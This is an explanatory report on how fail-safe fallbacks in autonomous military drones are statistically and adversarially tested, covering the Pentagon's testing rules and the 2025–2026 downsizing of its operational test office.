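Suppose a fallback fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if the failure rate were above about 3/n, testers would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If they see none, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

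| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/n is slightly too high when n is small. This row describes Park and Yoo's monitor, which detected simulated spoofing in all 20 runs. That is a good result for a research project, but the monitor could still miss one attack in seven.

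It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a fallback fails at most once in 1,000 times, the limit in the 1996 mines protocol. At ten trial flights a day, that is 300 days. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. If the designers then change the software to fix the fault, the earlier trials tested a different version, so strictly speaking the count starts again. Programmes are under pressure to keep counting the old trials, but doing so is reasonable only if the change could not have affected the rest of the fallback.

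An independent backup can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the drone's return function fails at most 10% of the time, and a separate timer that ends the flight fails at most 1% of the time. Both then fail together at most 0.1% of the time. Testers can show the first figure with 30 trials without a failure and the second with 300, so they need 330 trials instead of 3,000. Their confidence in the combined figure is somewhat less than 95%. The saving disappears if one cause, such as a flat battery, can disable both.

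Even so, live flights cannot provide these numbers for every state, because 3,000 trials in each of the 729 states would add up to nearly 2.2 million flights. In simulation, 1,000 processors could run that many trials in about a day and a half, at one minute of computing per trial. But a simulator only produces the failures its designers thought to include, so even millions of clean runs may show little about how a real antenna performs in the rain. It is therefore sensible to search for weak spots in simulation and then test the worst ones in live flights. The guidebook recommends automated searches for conditions in which a small change makes a large difference to the system's behaviour, because these are good candidates for live flights.

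### Why an enemy breaks the statistics

The 3/n rule assumes that conditions in service will resemble those in the trials and that one trial does not affect the next. These assumptions are fairly realistic for loose cables and fog, but less so for attacks, because an enemy chooses the conditions.

Suppose a drone's fallback fails against one jamming pattern in 1,000. Testers who try 3,000 patterns at random have a 5% chance of missing it. Under random interference, the drone would then fail about once in 1,000 flights. An enemy who discovers the pattern will use it every time, raising the failure rate from 0.1% to 100%. That enemy could stop all 100 drones in an attack by identical drones, whereas random interference would probably stop none.

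A jammer that pauses briefly every five seconds can evade a monitor that triggers only after five missed heartbeats in a row, and testers who run the jammer continuously would never discover this. An enemy also learns from each attack and can practise on captured drones, so a success rate measured last month may not hold this month.

Testers can use a team to play the enemy. The team should know how the fallback works, since a real enemy may find out, and should be free to change tactics after each flight. The most useful results are how long the team took to make the drone fail and what equipment it used. A fallback that a skilled team breaks in an afternoon with a cheap jammer is not ready, even after 3,000 trials without a failure. One that survives a month of attempts is more trustworthy, but testers cannot calculate a failure rate from that result.

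### What the Pentagon asks of testers

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries", so random trials alone would not satisfy it. If a weapon's software changes after its first operational tests, which are trials under realistic conditions of use, further testing must identify any new "operating states". The directive defines an operating state broadly as a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. Each new or revised state must then have its own tests.

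The directive also covers changes between states. A "state transition matrix" shows which states a system can move to from each of the others. For the example drone, the matrix would have 729 rows and 729 columns. If an update changes the matrix, the whole weapon may need operational testing again. An update that let the drone resume an attack when its link returned would clearly change the matrix, because it would add a path from the fallback to the attack. Changing a timeout from five seconds to ten probably would not, since the paths stay the same, although the drone would fly for twice as long before reacting.

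The extra tests happen "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which leaves much to that official's judgment. The directive says only that a change to the matrix "may" require retesting the whole weapon, and it sets no number of trials.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists combinatorial testing among the methods to use and defines negative testing as deliberately feeding a system invalid or unexpected inputs. It tells testers to explore failures and degraded states in simulation, where this is safe, and to keep some test data secret from the developers. They must also consider whether compressing a model has changed its behaviour, which matters for edge AI and for smaller backup models. Testers are to support ways for a fielded system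 to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

However, the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Pentagon plans to add them when the methods for testing them mature. The directive's general testing requirements still apply to weapons that use these techniques, but testers have less guidance on how to meet them.

The 2025 guidebook comes closest to describing fallback tests. Its section on "failure path testing" covers network failures, fallback options and graceful degradation, and recommends repeating the tests automatically after each software change. But the guidebook is advisory, so a programme office that is short of time can skip the tests.

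### The Pentagon's smaller test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work before the military buys them in large numbers. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. The office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

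Some posts have since returned. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, breaks down the authorised civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
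| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column adds up to 89 instead of 126, so it may leave out some posts. On these figures, the recovery has been weakest in the air, naval and land areas, which cover most drones and drone boats. Those areas together had 19 posts in January, 40% of their earlier number, while space and cyber had 75% of theirs.

The office also cut the list of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. That still left nearly six programmes for each civilian post in June 2025, compared with about two before the cuts. With 45 posts, there would be just under four programmes for each. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Staff have an interest in a larger office, but the workload figures support their account. GAO found that the changes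 had also streamlined some processes, and it did not identify a weapon that had failed because of the cuts.

Losing data may matter as much for fallback testing as losing staff, because rare failures are easier to find when analysts can compare results across many programmes. The end of a support contract disrupted the office's access to its central test data for about two months. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should build its own repository instead of relying on a contractor's.

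Many weapons were never on the list. In February 2026 it included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier", a faster route for buying weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing whichever route a weapon takes, even if it is not on the list. But the office evaluates only the weapons it oversees, so for the others, the service that wants the weapon also judges whether its fallback works.

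Outsiders have lost access too, because on 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the watchdog group POGO. In a letter of 12 August, published by Senator Warren (2026), lawmakers asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the reports. They pointed out that the 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. They also asked whether the office lacked experts in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. In June, the office was still comparing its staffing with its workload.

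Congress may go further. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill text dated 8 December, has sections on the office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports and a repository for test data. Another section would require test and training corridors for small drones. The corridors would be most useful for testing fallbacks if testers could jam radio links and satellite navigation there, because the cost of staging those conditions is one of the main reasons fallbacks get so little testing.
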